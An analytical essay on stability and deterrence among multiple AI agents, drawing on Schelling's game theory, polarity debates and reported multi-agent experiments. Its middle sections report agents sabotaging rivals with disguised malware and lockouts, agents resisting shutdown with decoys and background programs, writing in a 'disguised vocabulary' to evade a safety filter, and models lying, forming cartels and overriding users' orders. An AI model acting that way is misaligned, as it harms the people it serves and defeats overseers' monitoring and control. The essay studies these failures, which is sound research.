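# Stability among many AI agents with no shared history of confrontation

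## Deterrence and crisis stability among parties with no record of conflict

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harmful consequences. The theory developed around the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, which watched each other for four decades and learned from successive crises what the other would tolerate. AI agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves over many steps towards a goal someone has set, now pose the same problem under different conditions. An agent may share a network, market or battlefield with several agents it has never met, each working for a different operator (the person, company or state that deploys the agent and sets its goal). Whether such a group stays at peace depends partly on the number of parties and partly on what they know about one another from earlier disputes.

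### The basic terms

Deterrence works when a party's expected loss from an action exceeds its gain. The expected loss is the size of the threatened punishment multiplied by the chance, as that party sees it, that the punishment will be carried out. This perceived chance is the threat's credibility. If an attack would gain a rival 10 and the punishment would make it lose 100, the threat still fails if the rival puts the chance of punishment at 5%, because its expected loss is only 5. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a credible commitment as one in which a party binds itself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would bring it a large loss, and the others believe that it will follow through.

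A party whose threats have never been tested has no reputation to make them credible, but it can still commit itself in advance to carrying them out. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the leadership. Hammond and colleagues treat it as a warning, since nobody would have had much chance to stop the launch once the system had triggered. They also cite an accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

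Crisis stability is a narrower condition than deterrence. It holds when no party to a crisis gains by attacking first out of fear that another is about to attack. Two states that do not want to fight may still lack it, because in a crisis each may expect to be attacked if it waits. A party's first-strike incentive is what it expects to gain by attacking now rather than waiting. In the related security dilemma, steps that one party takes for its own safety make the others less safe. Software tools that find vulnerabilities are a current example, because a defender uses them to patch its own systems and an attacker can use them to break into someone else's. Such tools may shift the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the offence-defence balance.

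A dyadic model has exactly two parties, or treats a larger group as separate pairs. A multipolar situation has three or more parties strong enough to affect the outcome. Some things can happen only in a multipolar situation. A party can join a conflict after it has begun (late entry) or deliberately cause a war between two others (catalytic war), and it can be unclear who attacked.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

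The classic treatment of crisis stability is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank. Schelling asked whether small initial chances of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear what the other fears, when both players are rational and understand their predicament.

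The following payoffs are illustrative and are not Schelling's own. Each party chooses to wait or to attack. If all wait, each gets 3. A party that attacks alone gets 2, so nobody prefers war to peace. A party that attacks when another also attacks gets 1, and a party that waits while another attacks gets 0.

Let p be the chance that none of the others attacks. Waiting is then worth 3p on average, and attacking is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Waiting is better only if 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be above one half. With two parties, each should therefore wait as long as it thinks the chance that the other attacks, q, is below 50%.

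Each of n parties faces n − 1 others. If each of those others attacks independently with probability q, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^(n−1), and waiting is still the better choice for q up to 1 − 2^(−1/(n−1)). The first column of figures below gives that limit.

| Parties | Limit on q, others act independently | Same, when waiting under attack yields 0.5 | Limit on q, others always act alike |
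|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 29% | 42% | 50% |
| 5 | 16% | 24% | 50% |
| 9 | 8% | 13% | 50% |

A party that puts the chance of attack by each of the others at 20% should wait in a group of three, since waiting is worth 1.92 and attacking 1.64. If only the size of the group changes, to five, the party should attack, since attacking is then worth 1.41 and waiting 1.23.

The multiplier applies when the parties can reason about one another. Suppose all five hold the 20% estimate and know that the others do too. Each can then work out that the others ought to attack, so its estimate jumps from 20% to near certainty. In the group of three, each party can work out by the same reasoning that the others ought to wait, and fear subsides. The limit is therefore a tipping point, and adding parties lowers it.

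A dyadic model also fails here. An analyst who split the group of five into its ten pairs would find every pair stable, with fear at 20%, well below the 50% limit, and would wrongly conclude that the group was stable too.

Some of the assumptions behind this result favor pessimism, including the size of the penalty for being caught waiting. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a force able to survive an attack puts its owner in a good position against "accidental", "preemptive" and "false alarm" attacks. In the game, such a force raises the payoff for waiting under attack. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, as in the third column of the table, a party in a group of five now waits despite its 20% fear of attack.

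Bystanders could have the same effect by punishing a lone attacker. If the punishment cuts the attacker's payoff from 2 to 1, the limits are identical to those in the third column. A larger group has more bystanders, which might in principle offset the destabilizing effect of its size. But for nine parties to have the same 50% limit as two, the payoff for attacking alone would have to fall from 2 to −252. A nuclear arsenal might be enough to impose that loss, but a trade sanction would not.

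The assumption of independence is also questionable, especially for AI agents. Agents that run on the same model or follow similar instructions may make the same choice at the same moment. If the others always act alike, a party in effect faces a single opponent, and the limit stays at 50% for any number of them. But this correlation makes attacks rarer and larger. With eight others who each attack independently with a probability of 8%, the chance that at least one attacks is about 49%, and usually only one or two will. If the eight act alike, the chance of any attack is 8%, but all eight attack at once.

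The game also shows why no single measure of stability is enough. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone waiting is an equilibrium here whatever the number of parties, because 3 is more than 2, so checking only whether a peaceful equilibrium exists would give the same result for two parties and for nine. Experiments can also measure how often conflict breaks out over many runs, how soon it starts, how many parties attack, and whether it ends in a truce, a victory or a collapse that ruins everyone. The historical record of wars allows most of the same measurements on a much smaller sample. These measures can rank the same groups differently. Correlated agents may fight rarely but all together, and a group that fights early may also settle early. Fear of attack is only one cause of war. Parties may also fight because no division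 of the stakes suits them all, which is a question about the bargaining range.

### What a record of past disputes changes

The whole calculation depends on q, which a party usually estimates from a shared history of confrontation, meaning past disputes in which the same parties learned how the others respond. After the crises over Berlin and Cuba, Washington and Moscow each had some idea of which moves the other would fight over and how seriously it meant its threats. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments also set up a hotline between their capitals so that in the next emergency they could ask before they acted.

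History matters to warning as well as to threats. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A party that has watched its neighbour for years can recognise the neighbour's harmless activity. A newcomer has to guess how sensitive its warning system should be, and the risk of a false alarm somewhere rises as the group grows. Suppose each party has an independent 1% risk per month of a false alarm about each of the others. With two parties, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2% a month. With nine parties, each watching eight others, there are 72 possible sources of false alarm, and the chance is 52%.

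Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different countries' driving rules. One learned the American rule for yielding to an emergency vehicle (pull to the right) and the other learned the Indian rule (pull to the left). When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both agents had the same goal, and each was competent by the rules it had learned, but as strangers they had no shared convention, and a single meeting gave them no chance to develop one. The result is more relevant to coordination than to war, since neither agent stood to gain from the other's loss, but an agent that misreads a helpful move could also misread a defensive one.

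Despite these apparent advantages of a record of conflict, states that have clashed repeatedly have historically been more likely to go to war with each other. In international relations, an "enduring rivalry" is a pair of states that has had many militarized disputes over a long period. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and class 63 of them as enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and its Arab neighbours. Goertz and Diehl (1992) found that enduring rivalries were the setting for more than half of all interstate wars since 1816. At the extreme, such a pair was almost eight times as likely to experience a war as two states in an isolated conflict.

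The pairs of states with the most practice at confrontation account for most wars, which is strong evidence against the view that such practice teaches restraint. It is weaker evidence than it looks that the history itself does the damage, because rivals have more disputes and so more occasions for war. Suppose, for illustration, that every dispute carries the same 5% chance of war whoever is involved. A pair with one dispute then has a 5% chance of ever fighting, and a pair with ten has about a 40% chance, eight times as high, although the tenth dispute was no more dangerous than the first. The underlying quarrel may also contribute to the wars. India and Pakistan, for example, have both a long record and a reason for having one, and a count of wars can't easily separate the effects of the two. Scholars also disagree on which pairs to count as rivals, with lists running from a few dozen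 rivalries to nearly three hundred.

The comparison is also limited as a guide to parties with no shared history, because its baseline is pairs of states in an isolated conflict, which already have a dispute. Most pairs of states have never come close to a dispute, usually because they have nothing to fight about, so their peacefulness is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

The game suggests one more reason why ignorance need not be worse. Suppose there are nine parties, and the other eight are either all steady, and never attack, or all jumpy, each attacking independently with a probability of 20%. A party with no record of them thinks both equally likely. It puts the chance that nobody attacks at about 58%, so it waits. A party with a full record would know which kind it faced, and would wait if the others were steady and attack if they were jumpy. Knowledge would therefore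 lead it to attack in half the cases where ignorance would lead it to wait. It would also attack if told that each of the others attacks with a probability of exactly 10%, the average of the two. Other numbers would give the opposite result. A history moves the estimate of q up or down according to what happened in it, while a party without one is left with its prior guess, which may understate the danger.

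### How the question reached AI

Most work on AI safety has examined one system at a time. In a 2025 report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues tried to describe what this approach leaves out. They sort failures among agents into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, as on the simulated road. Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome among parties with partly overlapping interests that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Examples include wars and the overfishing of a lake.

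Two of the report's arguments bear directly on stability. First, making each agent faithful to its operator does not prevent conflict if the operators' interests diverge. Three coding agents with conflicting orders, for example, may each be doing exactly what its operator asked. Second, developers test systems in isolation even though those systems will interact once deployed. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, acknowledged that most of the dynamics in question had not yet emerged, so the case then rested on analogies, small experiments and theory.

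A 2024 experiment put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. This suggests that a group with no history of conflict can still escalate, but because every run had eight nations, the experiment can't show whether eight escalate more than two.

AI agents will normally have no record of one another. An operator can create an agent in seconds, delete it after one task and deploy it under a new name, so there may be nothing for a reputation to attach to. Hammond and colleagues discuss unique agent identifiers as a partial remedy, because a reputation system needs to recognize an agent that has broken its word before. They also point out that agents that can't learn from past dealings need another way to exchange information, such as direct communication, and that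 split-second decisions may leave no time for it. More contact does not always help. In GovSim, a benchmark where language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, agents built a history as they interacted, but one agent's overuse often led the others to retaliate by taking more. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

Without a record of conflict, AI systems may be able to rely on substitutes that states lack. Many agents derive from the same underlying model, which may make it easier for them to predict one another at a first meeting. Some decision theorists also argue that an agent facing a near copy of itself should treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. In the game above, such an agent would compare everyone waiting, worth 3, with everyone attacking, worth 1, and would always wait. The argument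 is contested even among philosophers, and it gives no protection when the resemblance is only apparent. Similarity also has dangers, as Hammond and colleagues note in discussing the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Programs with similar strategies can all sell at once when they respond to the same signals.

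Parties can set up communication channels before a crisis shows them why they are useful. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that cooperating with potential enemies against surprise attack is compatible with a national military policy and may even improve one's own military position. His reasoning requires the parties to share an interest in avoiding a mistaken war, but not to have fought before.

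The AI security literature took up the other half of the problem, the number of parties, a few months after the Hammond report. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) observed that analyses of offence and defence in AI security "focus on dyadic engagements", weighing one adversary's capabilities against another's. They argued that when there are many agents, power and risk are spread over actors with different incentives, skills and constraints, and that research should examine how the whole collection holds up. They offer this as an agenda and do not propose a model to replace the pairwise one. They also claim, more broadly, that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can make up an unsafe system. The group of five is a small example, since all ten of its pairs are stable but the group as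 a whole is not.

Deterrence also depends on attribution, or establishing who did what, and a third party can make this harder even if nobody's fears change. The victim of a deliberate attack knows who launched it when there are only two parties, but may not when there are three. This weakens the threat of retaliation, because the attacker can hope that someone else will be blamed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest signed records of agents' actions and traceable identities as ways to link attacks to attackers, but warn that malicious agents may disguise their part and that some failures have no culprit.

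## Three coding agents with conflicting orders

Operators can give their agents incompatible orders without knowing it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports an experiment in which researchers gave agents such orders on purpose. They started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and told them to rewrite the same application backend, the part that runs on a server. The backend was written in Python and sat on a fourth machine that all three agents could reach. One agent had to move it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 of these episodes for every model they tested.

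Only one version can serve as the backend, so an agent that carries out its order prevents the other two from carrying out theirs. This conflict is harsher than the game in the first section, where peace was the best outcome for everyone and an agent would attack only out of fear. Here, an agent that cared only about its order would do better to shut the others out than to leave them alone, even if it was sure they meant no harm. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so the first to attack could remove the others' access and leave them unable to retaliate.

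### From interference to sabotage

When an agent installed its own version, it replaced another agent's, and later found its own replaced. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, when in fact another agent had a different order. An agent could easily have checked this by leaving a note and waiting for an answer, but the agents usually turned to sabotage, which grew more aggressive as others retaliated. Anthropic reports that agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. It describes some of the code as self-replicating malware.

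Part of this escalation is a security dilemma. An agent can protect its work with a program that stops whatever replaces its version. To the agent whose replacement is stopped, the program is an attack that repeats until somebody switches it off.

In one transcript, a Rust agent running on Opus 4.6, an older model, planned to disguise its program as the TypeScript agent's own so that the TypeScript agent's defences would leave it alone. That trick would work just as well with only two agents. Disguising code as an innocent third agent's is more dangerous, because the victim may blame the wrong agent and retaliate against it. Anthropic observed disguises of this kind but does not describe a case of mistaken retaliation.

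The experiment is a weak test of the idea that copies of one model would be less suspicious of one another because they find one another easy to predict. The agents did not know at the start that other agents were present, let alone that those agents were copies. An agent told from the start that two copies of itself were working on the same server might have behaved quite differently.

### How the conflicts ended

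Anthropic sorts the episodes by outcome. A conflict ended by force when one agent locked the others out, and by passivity when all but one gave up. It ended in a truce when all three agreed to stand down or to some other resolution. The remaining conflicts were still going after four hours.

Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its most capable model at its release in June 2026, reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. With 120 runs, the true truce rate for Mythos 5 in this scenario is probably between 93% and 99%.

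The models also differed in speed. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved. But truces did not simply rise with capability. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the results, points out that Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, came second to Mythos 5.

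In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologized to one another in text files or in notes attached to code changes. They removed their malicious programs, explained that their orders clashed and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Anthropic attributes the difference between models partly to whether an agent considers what the others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their orders. Anthropic suggests the difference also depends on whether a highly autonomous agent still knows when to stop and defer to a human.

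The explanation is plausible because each episode changed course when an agent realized that what it had taken for hostility came from conflicting orders. But it is based on reading transcripts. The researchers report no experiment that varies only whether agents consider each other's orders, for example by prompting the older models to do so and then counting the truces.

The number of parties affects passive endings most directly. One withdrawal is enough to end a conflict between two agents, but among three, two must withdraw. Suppose each agent has an independent 30% chance of withdrawing within the first hour. The chance that the conflict ends this way in that hour is then 51% with two agents and 22% with three.

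The 98% figure also counts as peaceful some episodes in which an agent used force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its action, and the group settled into a truce. Elsewhere Anthropic writes that these models "often" locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively, and it warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. For crisis stability, it is more relevant to count the episodes in which any agent ever shut out another. Mythos 5 looks very stable by final outcomes but would look worse by that count, possibly much worse.

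The agents could undo the damage because it was slight. Restoring an account takes moments, and the only loss is time. A state cannot restore an army it has destroyed, so these runs are weak evidence about whether a war that starts with a successful first strike could end in a negotiated peace. They are better evidence about conflicts over computer systems, but only where the damage leaves a backup intact. Locking an agent out may also have made the truce easier to reach, since the agent in control could offer to restore access while it was itself safe.

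Removing the means of attack would prevent lockouts. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, recommends isolating agents' working environments from core systems and giving each agent only the access it needs. This would reduce the first-strike incentive described in the first section by making a first strike impossible, but it would not have settled which language the backend should use.

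### The tournament

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents proposed building the application in each of the three languages, measuring performance and keeping the winner. Rust programs tend to run fast, and the Rust agent judged in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and told itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won in the episode Anthropic describes, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded the codebase and gave up their users' orders.

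It is not obvious why the agents accepted a test that favored a rival. Suppose an agent cares only about having its own language in use, and let s be the chance that continued fighting leaves no version running. If the three are equally good at sabotage, each has a (1 − s)/3 chance of winning the fight. A Go agent that thinks its language has a 10% chance of winning the test should accept only if (1 − s)/3 is below 10%, so s must be above 70%. For a TypeScript agent that thinks its language has a 2% chance, s must be above 94%. Mythos-class agents often managed to lock the others out, so they had little reason to think s was that high.

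The losers therefore probably cared about something besides their orders. They may have wanted to keep the server working. In another episode, a Mythos Preview agent weighed a lockout that might harm "real colleagues" against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. The losers may also have cared about the kind of standard the Rust agent proposed. Faster software benefits its users, so an agent could accept the result as a reason to yield and not only as a defeat. Each agent could also check the measurement itself, which left nothing to argue about afterwards.

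The Rust agent needed the others' consent, which limited how self-serving its test could be. The others would have had no reason to agree to a measure chosen so that only Rust could win, and the Rust agent knew they might notice. People who need to agree on something also often settle on an option that stands out to all of them, even when it suits some better than others. Schelling calls this a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Copies of one model are likely to find the same option obvious. A performance test is an obvious way to choose between programming languages, and it would probably occur to a Go agent as readily as to a Rust agent.

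A third agent may have made the speed test easier to accept. With only Rust and Go on the server, each would have a (1 − s)/2 chance of winning a fight, and the same Go agent should hold out unless s was above 80%. Adding a third agent lowers what each can expect from fighting, but a weak one like TypeScript hardly changes Go's chances in a speed test. Three parties might settle more easily than two in this respect, although nobody has tested it.

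Anthropic calls the tournament a commitment device, but it does not meet Hammond and colleagues' definition of a credible commitment, because nothing prevented the agents from backing out or made them worse off if they did. The losers kept whatever skills and access they had used in the fight. The agreement held because they chose to honor it. That is encouraging, but the group would have had no protection against an agent willing to enter the tournament and ignore the result.

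*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a settlement they took no part in. It proposes that rules the agents can't renegotiate should make the final decision about whether a task is complete. The truces in which agents stopped and called for a human meet this objection because they return the choice to people, but in the tournament the agents made the choice themselves.

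This affects how far the truces would carry over to other settings. An operator that expects its agent to give way in a contest can order it not to. If all three operators did so, the agents could no longer use the tournament, and the outcome might look more like the episodes with the older models. Anthropic's researchers do not report varying how firmly the orders told the agents to persist, which rival companies or governments would probably change first.

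### Copies that act alike

The first section raised the possibility that agents built on the same model would act alike, and several of Anthropic's other experiments measured how often they do. In an early version of one, 30 agents started at the same moment to build a text-based fantasy game together, and 18 of them gave the same name to their branch, a separate copy of the shared code to work on. In a writing workshop, agents in several runs gave their first stories the same title, although the researchers had suggested no subject. When another group had to make "something impressive", more than half chose one of two projects, and those who chose the same project ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

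Testing agents in pairs would understate this. Two agents picked at random from those 30 have only a 35% chance of both having chosen the popular name. The chance that at least two share it is 65% among three agents and 93% among five. An engineer who tested agents two at a time would see no clash in most trials, then get one almost every time in a group of five.

These examples show that copies have similar tendencies, not that they attack at the same moment. Copies with the same tendency can still decide independently, in which case the first section's limits for independent attackers apply. But an outsider may not know the tendency, and a wrong guess about it would be wrong for every copy.

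Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma comes closer to a simultaneous attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The agents, which could communicate, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, ruining their combined reward. With more varied players, some might have kept cooperating longer, making the loss smaller or slower.

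A group can also collapse without hostility. In another experiment, the agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Each agent's behavior would have been reasonable if it were alone, but the damage came from all of them doing the same thing. Because the figure comes from a single run, it doesn't show how often this happens.

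Similarity can also lead to peace. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. The sellers avoided a price war at the buyers' expense, much as the truce in the tournament hurt two of the users. The same family of models defected together in one game and cooperated against outsiders in another. Acting alike makes the outcome more extreme but does not determine which outcome the group reaches.

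The copies in the coding experiment did not always act alike either. In a passive ending, one agent persists while two others give up, and in a forced ending, one agent locks out the rest. The copies ran the same model but had different languages, different histories within the episode and different timing. A locked-out copy also faced a different decision from the copy that had locked it out. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models, but still to be far more alike than people are.

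### The missing comparisons

The experiment shows that three agents with no shared history can fall into a destructive conflict and that some models can get out of it. It can't show that three agents are worse than two, because every episode had three. Two agents with incompatible orders and administrator rights could also go through the usual sequence of misreading each other, sabotaging each other and calling a truce. Running the same scenario with two agents and with five would show whether the number matters.

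In the game-building experiment, Anthropic varied the size of the group from 10 to 80 agents. As the group grew, the share of the older models' proposed changes that entered the finished code fell steeply. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared code extensively and still got its changes accepted. The agents all had the same goal, so these results are about congestion, but they suggest that one way a large group can avoid conflict is for its members to leave one another alone. The three agents with conflicting orders could not do this because they shared one backend.

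*Worse Together*, a follow-up by Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), adds some of the missing variety. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. This comparison isolates the effect of dividing the work among agents, which the coding experiment could not do. The problems varied considerably with the model and the setting, and included teams that stalled as they grew and agents that overrode other users' requests. A larger group may be prone to stalling without being prone to sabotage.

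Remedies also differed by setting. Agents placing group orders did better when they had to read their messages first. Agents sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. That fits the coding experiment, where nobody had set priorities among the three users and there was no leader to do it. However, the follow-up's everyday tasks had much lower stakes, and they did not give the agents directly incompatible instructions like those that started the fight over the backend.

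The coding experiment also didn't test mixed groups. Every episode used copies of a single model, so the 98% applies to groups made up only of Mythos 5 agents. One Mythos 5 agent working with two Opus 4.6 agents might propose a truce and be locked out in response, or it might equally lead them to a settlement they would not have found themselves. The published results don't show which would happen, and a shared server in a real company could easily host such a mixture.

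The most relevant comparison for strangers would be between three agents that remember meeting in earlier episodes and three that have never met. Anthropic's report has only indirect evidence on this. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. Newer models were better at noticing the contradictions and discounting the liar, so even a short record can evidently teach a capable model whom to distrust. It is unclear whether a record would also teach a model that a rival is harmless, which is what the coding agents needed to learn.

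The truce rate also depends on how Anthropic trained these models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which Anderson wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a case in which training changed how agents treat one another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by adversarial agents and to do well in business tasks, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. When Anthropic removed this training from Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. Anderson argues that pressure to resist other agents may tie a model more closely to its current goal. A developer that trains agents not to let rivals talk them out of their orders might therefore get fewer truces without intending more conflict.

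### The case in Anthropic's own traffic

Anthropic writes that a behavior it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not identify the case. The closest match on record is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing before release. It came out two months earlier and uses the same phrase, "turf wars". Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5 had found one instance, in which agents working on maths problems sometimes started by accident in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of them shut down the other agents there and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, using disguises, decoys and background programs.

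These agents did not have conflicting orders. One agent solving a maths problem does not prevent another from solving one, and all of them could have finished if they had waited, though perhaps more slowly. Each agent seems to have attacked partly to avoid being stopped, which makes this case closer to the reciprocal fear described in the first section than the staged fight over the backend was. It is also more worrying, because an operator can more easily check whether it has given agents incompatible orders than rule out every shared file.

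The maths agents also got the cause wrong. Some concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of particular words in their reasoning, and began to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The agents in the coding experiment at least knew that someone was responsible, whereas these agents blamed a filter for attacks by copies of themselves. Their disguised vocabulary could only make their behavior harder to monitor.

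Agents that share a workspace do not always end up in a turf war, but they can still waste work by behaving alike. Anthropic has described a group of agents that were all trying to compile the Linux kernel in one codebase. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes.

None of this shows how often real conflicts occur. Anthropic's monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and agents killing one another's processes were rarer still. But most of those outputs presumably came from agents that didn't share a workspace with other agents. A more useful figure would be how often agents that share a workspace fight, which Anthropic has not published. Every group in the experiment had a conflict built in, so the 98% describes only how conflicts between Mythos 5 agents end once they have begun.

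## Two agents against three in a repeated attack game

Anthropic's coding experiment left open whether three agents are more dangerous than two. International relations scholars have debated the same question about states since the 1960s. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested it on language models by having them play a simple attack game in pairs and in groups of three.

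### The dispute over polarity

The Cold War world was bipolar, with two dominant powers, while Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with five great powers. The theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that a bipolar world is safer. On his account, each Cold War superpower could survive an attack and strike back, and each was strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty about relative strength increases with the number of states, and that it is hard to judge how well a coalition will hold together.

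Mearsheimer (1990), in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, began by counting the pairs of great powers that could go to war. Two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten, so war is more likely among several powers if other things are equal. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, had argued that other things are not equal, and expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. A government has limited attention, and a quarrel needs some minimum share of it to grow into an arms race or a war. With more powers to watch, a government can give each one less attention. A rival on one issue is also more likely to be an ally on another.

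The disagreement depends on how fast the risk of war within each pair falls as the group grows. Suppose two powers that watch only each other have a 10% chance of war in a given decade. If every pair had that risk, three powers would have a 27% chance of at least one war. If a pair's risk is proportional to the attention each power gives the other, which halves when there are two others to watch, each pair has a 5% risk and the total is 14%, still worse than with two powers. Deutsch and Singer's argument requires the risk to fall faster than that. If a war requires attention from both sides, so that halving each side's attention cuts the risk to a quarter, each pair has a 2.5% risk and the total is 7%.

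Mearsheimer also gave reasons that do not depend on the number of pairs. Among three or more powers, two can gang up on a third, and an aggressor can misjudge who will oppose it, as Germany did in 1914 and 1939. In a longer journal version of the argument, *Back to the Future* (1990), he added that two main opponents settle their "rules of the road" over time and learn how far they can push each other, whereas shifting coalitions keep disrupting those rules. Two parties that have never met have had no chance to settle such rules, so they lack this advantage over three strangers.

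Mearsheimer conceded that his case "rests chiefly on deduction". The European state system was multipolar from its beginnings until 1945, so there was no earlier bipolar period to compare. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) looked for a comparison in the wars of the major powers between 1815 and 1965, and found that the two sides of the debate had partly meant different things by bipolarity. Waltz meant how far strength is concentrated in two states, while Deutsch and Singer meant whether alliances sort states into two hostile blocs. Over the whole period the two measures were almost uncorrelated.

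When the two strongest powers held more than half of all the major powers' capabilities, three quarters of the wars were small. When they held less, three quarters were large, including both world wars. Wars were no more frequent in the multipolar years, which made up 34% of the period and had 27% of the wars. The results for alliances were less consistent. In the twentieth century a move away from two blocs coincided with less war, as Deutsch and Singer expected, but in the nineteenth century it coincided with more. These are correlations over a modest number of wars, and Wayman warned against inferring causes from them.

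### The rules of the game

In each round of Chupilkin's game, all agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for an agent is to attack while the others do nothing, followed by nobody attacking, then everyone attacking, and finally doing nothing while another attacks. Chupilkin described this ranking to the models in words, without numbers. He told them that the number of rounds was unknown, but the program always stopped after ten.

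Each agent kept a private history of its own choices and reasons and could not see the others' reasoning. But because any attack ends the game, an agent that reached the second round could infer that nobody had attacked in the first.

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet, and every group consisted of copies of one model. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each of four conditions, or 80 games per condition. He counted a game as a war if anyone attacked. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The rates for the separate models can be worked out from his within-model comparisons and leave-one-out checks together.

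| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All models | Wars that began in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents, public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

In this game, unlike the one in the first section, a lone attacker does better than it would in peace. An agent that considers only the current round therefore gains by attacking, even if it has no fear of the others. Restraint is worthwhile only because of the prospect of further rounds of peace.

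### Separating arithmetic from behaviour

Some of the rise from 65% to 81.3% is due to the number of agents alone. A game stays peaceful only if every agent holds back, so a third agent raises the war rate even if it is no more aggressive than the other two. If 65% of pairs fight, 35% do not, so independent agents would each hold back with probability √0.35, or 59%. Three such agents would all hold back in 0.59³ of games, or 21%, and would fight in the other 79%. The observed 81.3% amounts to only about two more wars in 80 games.

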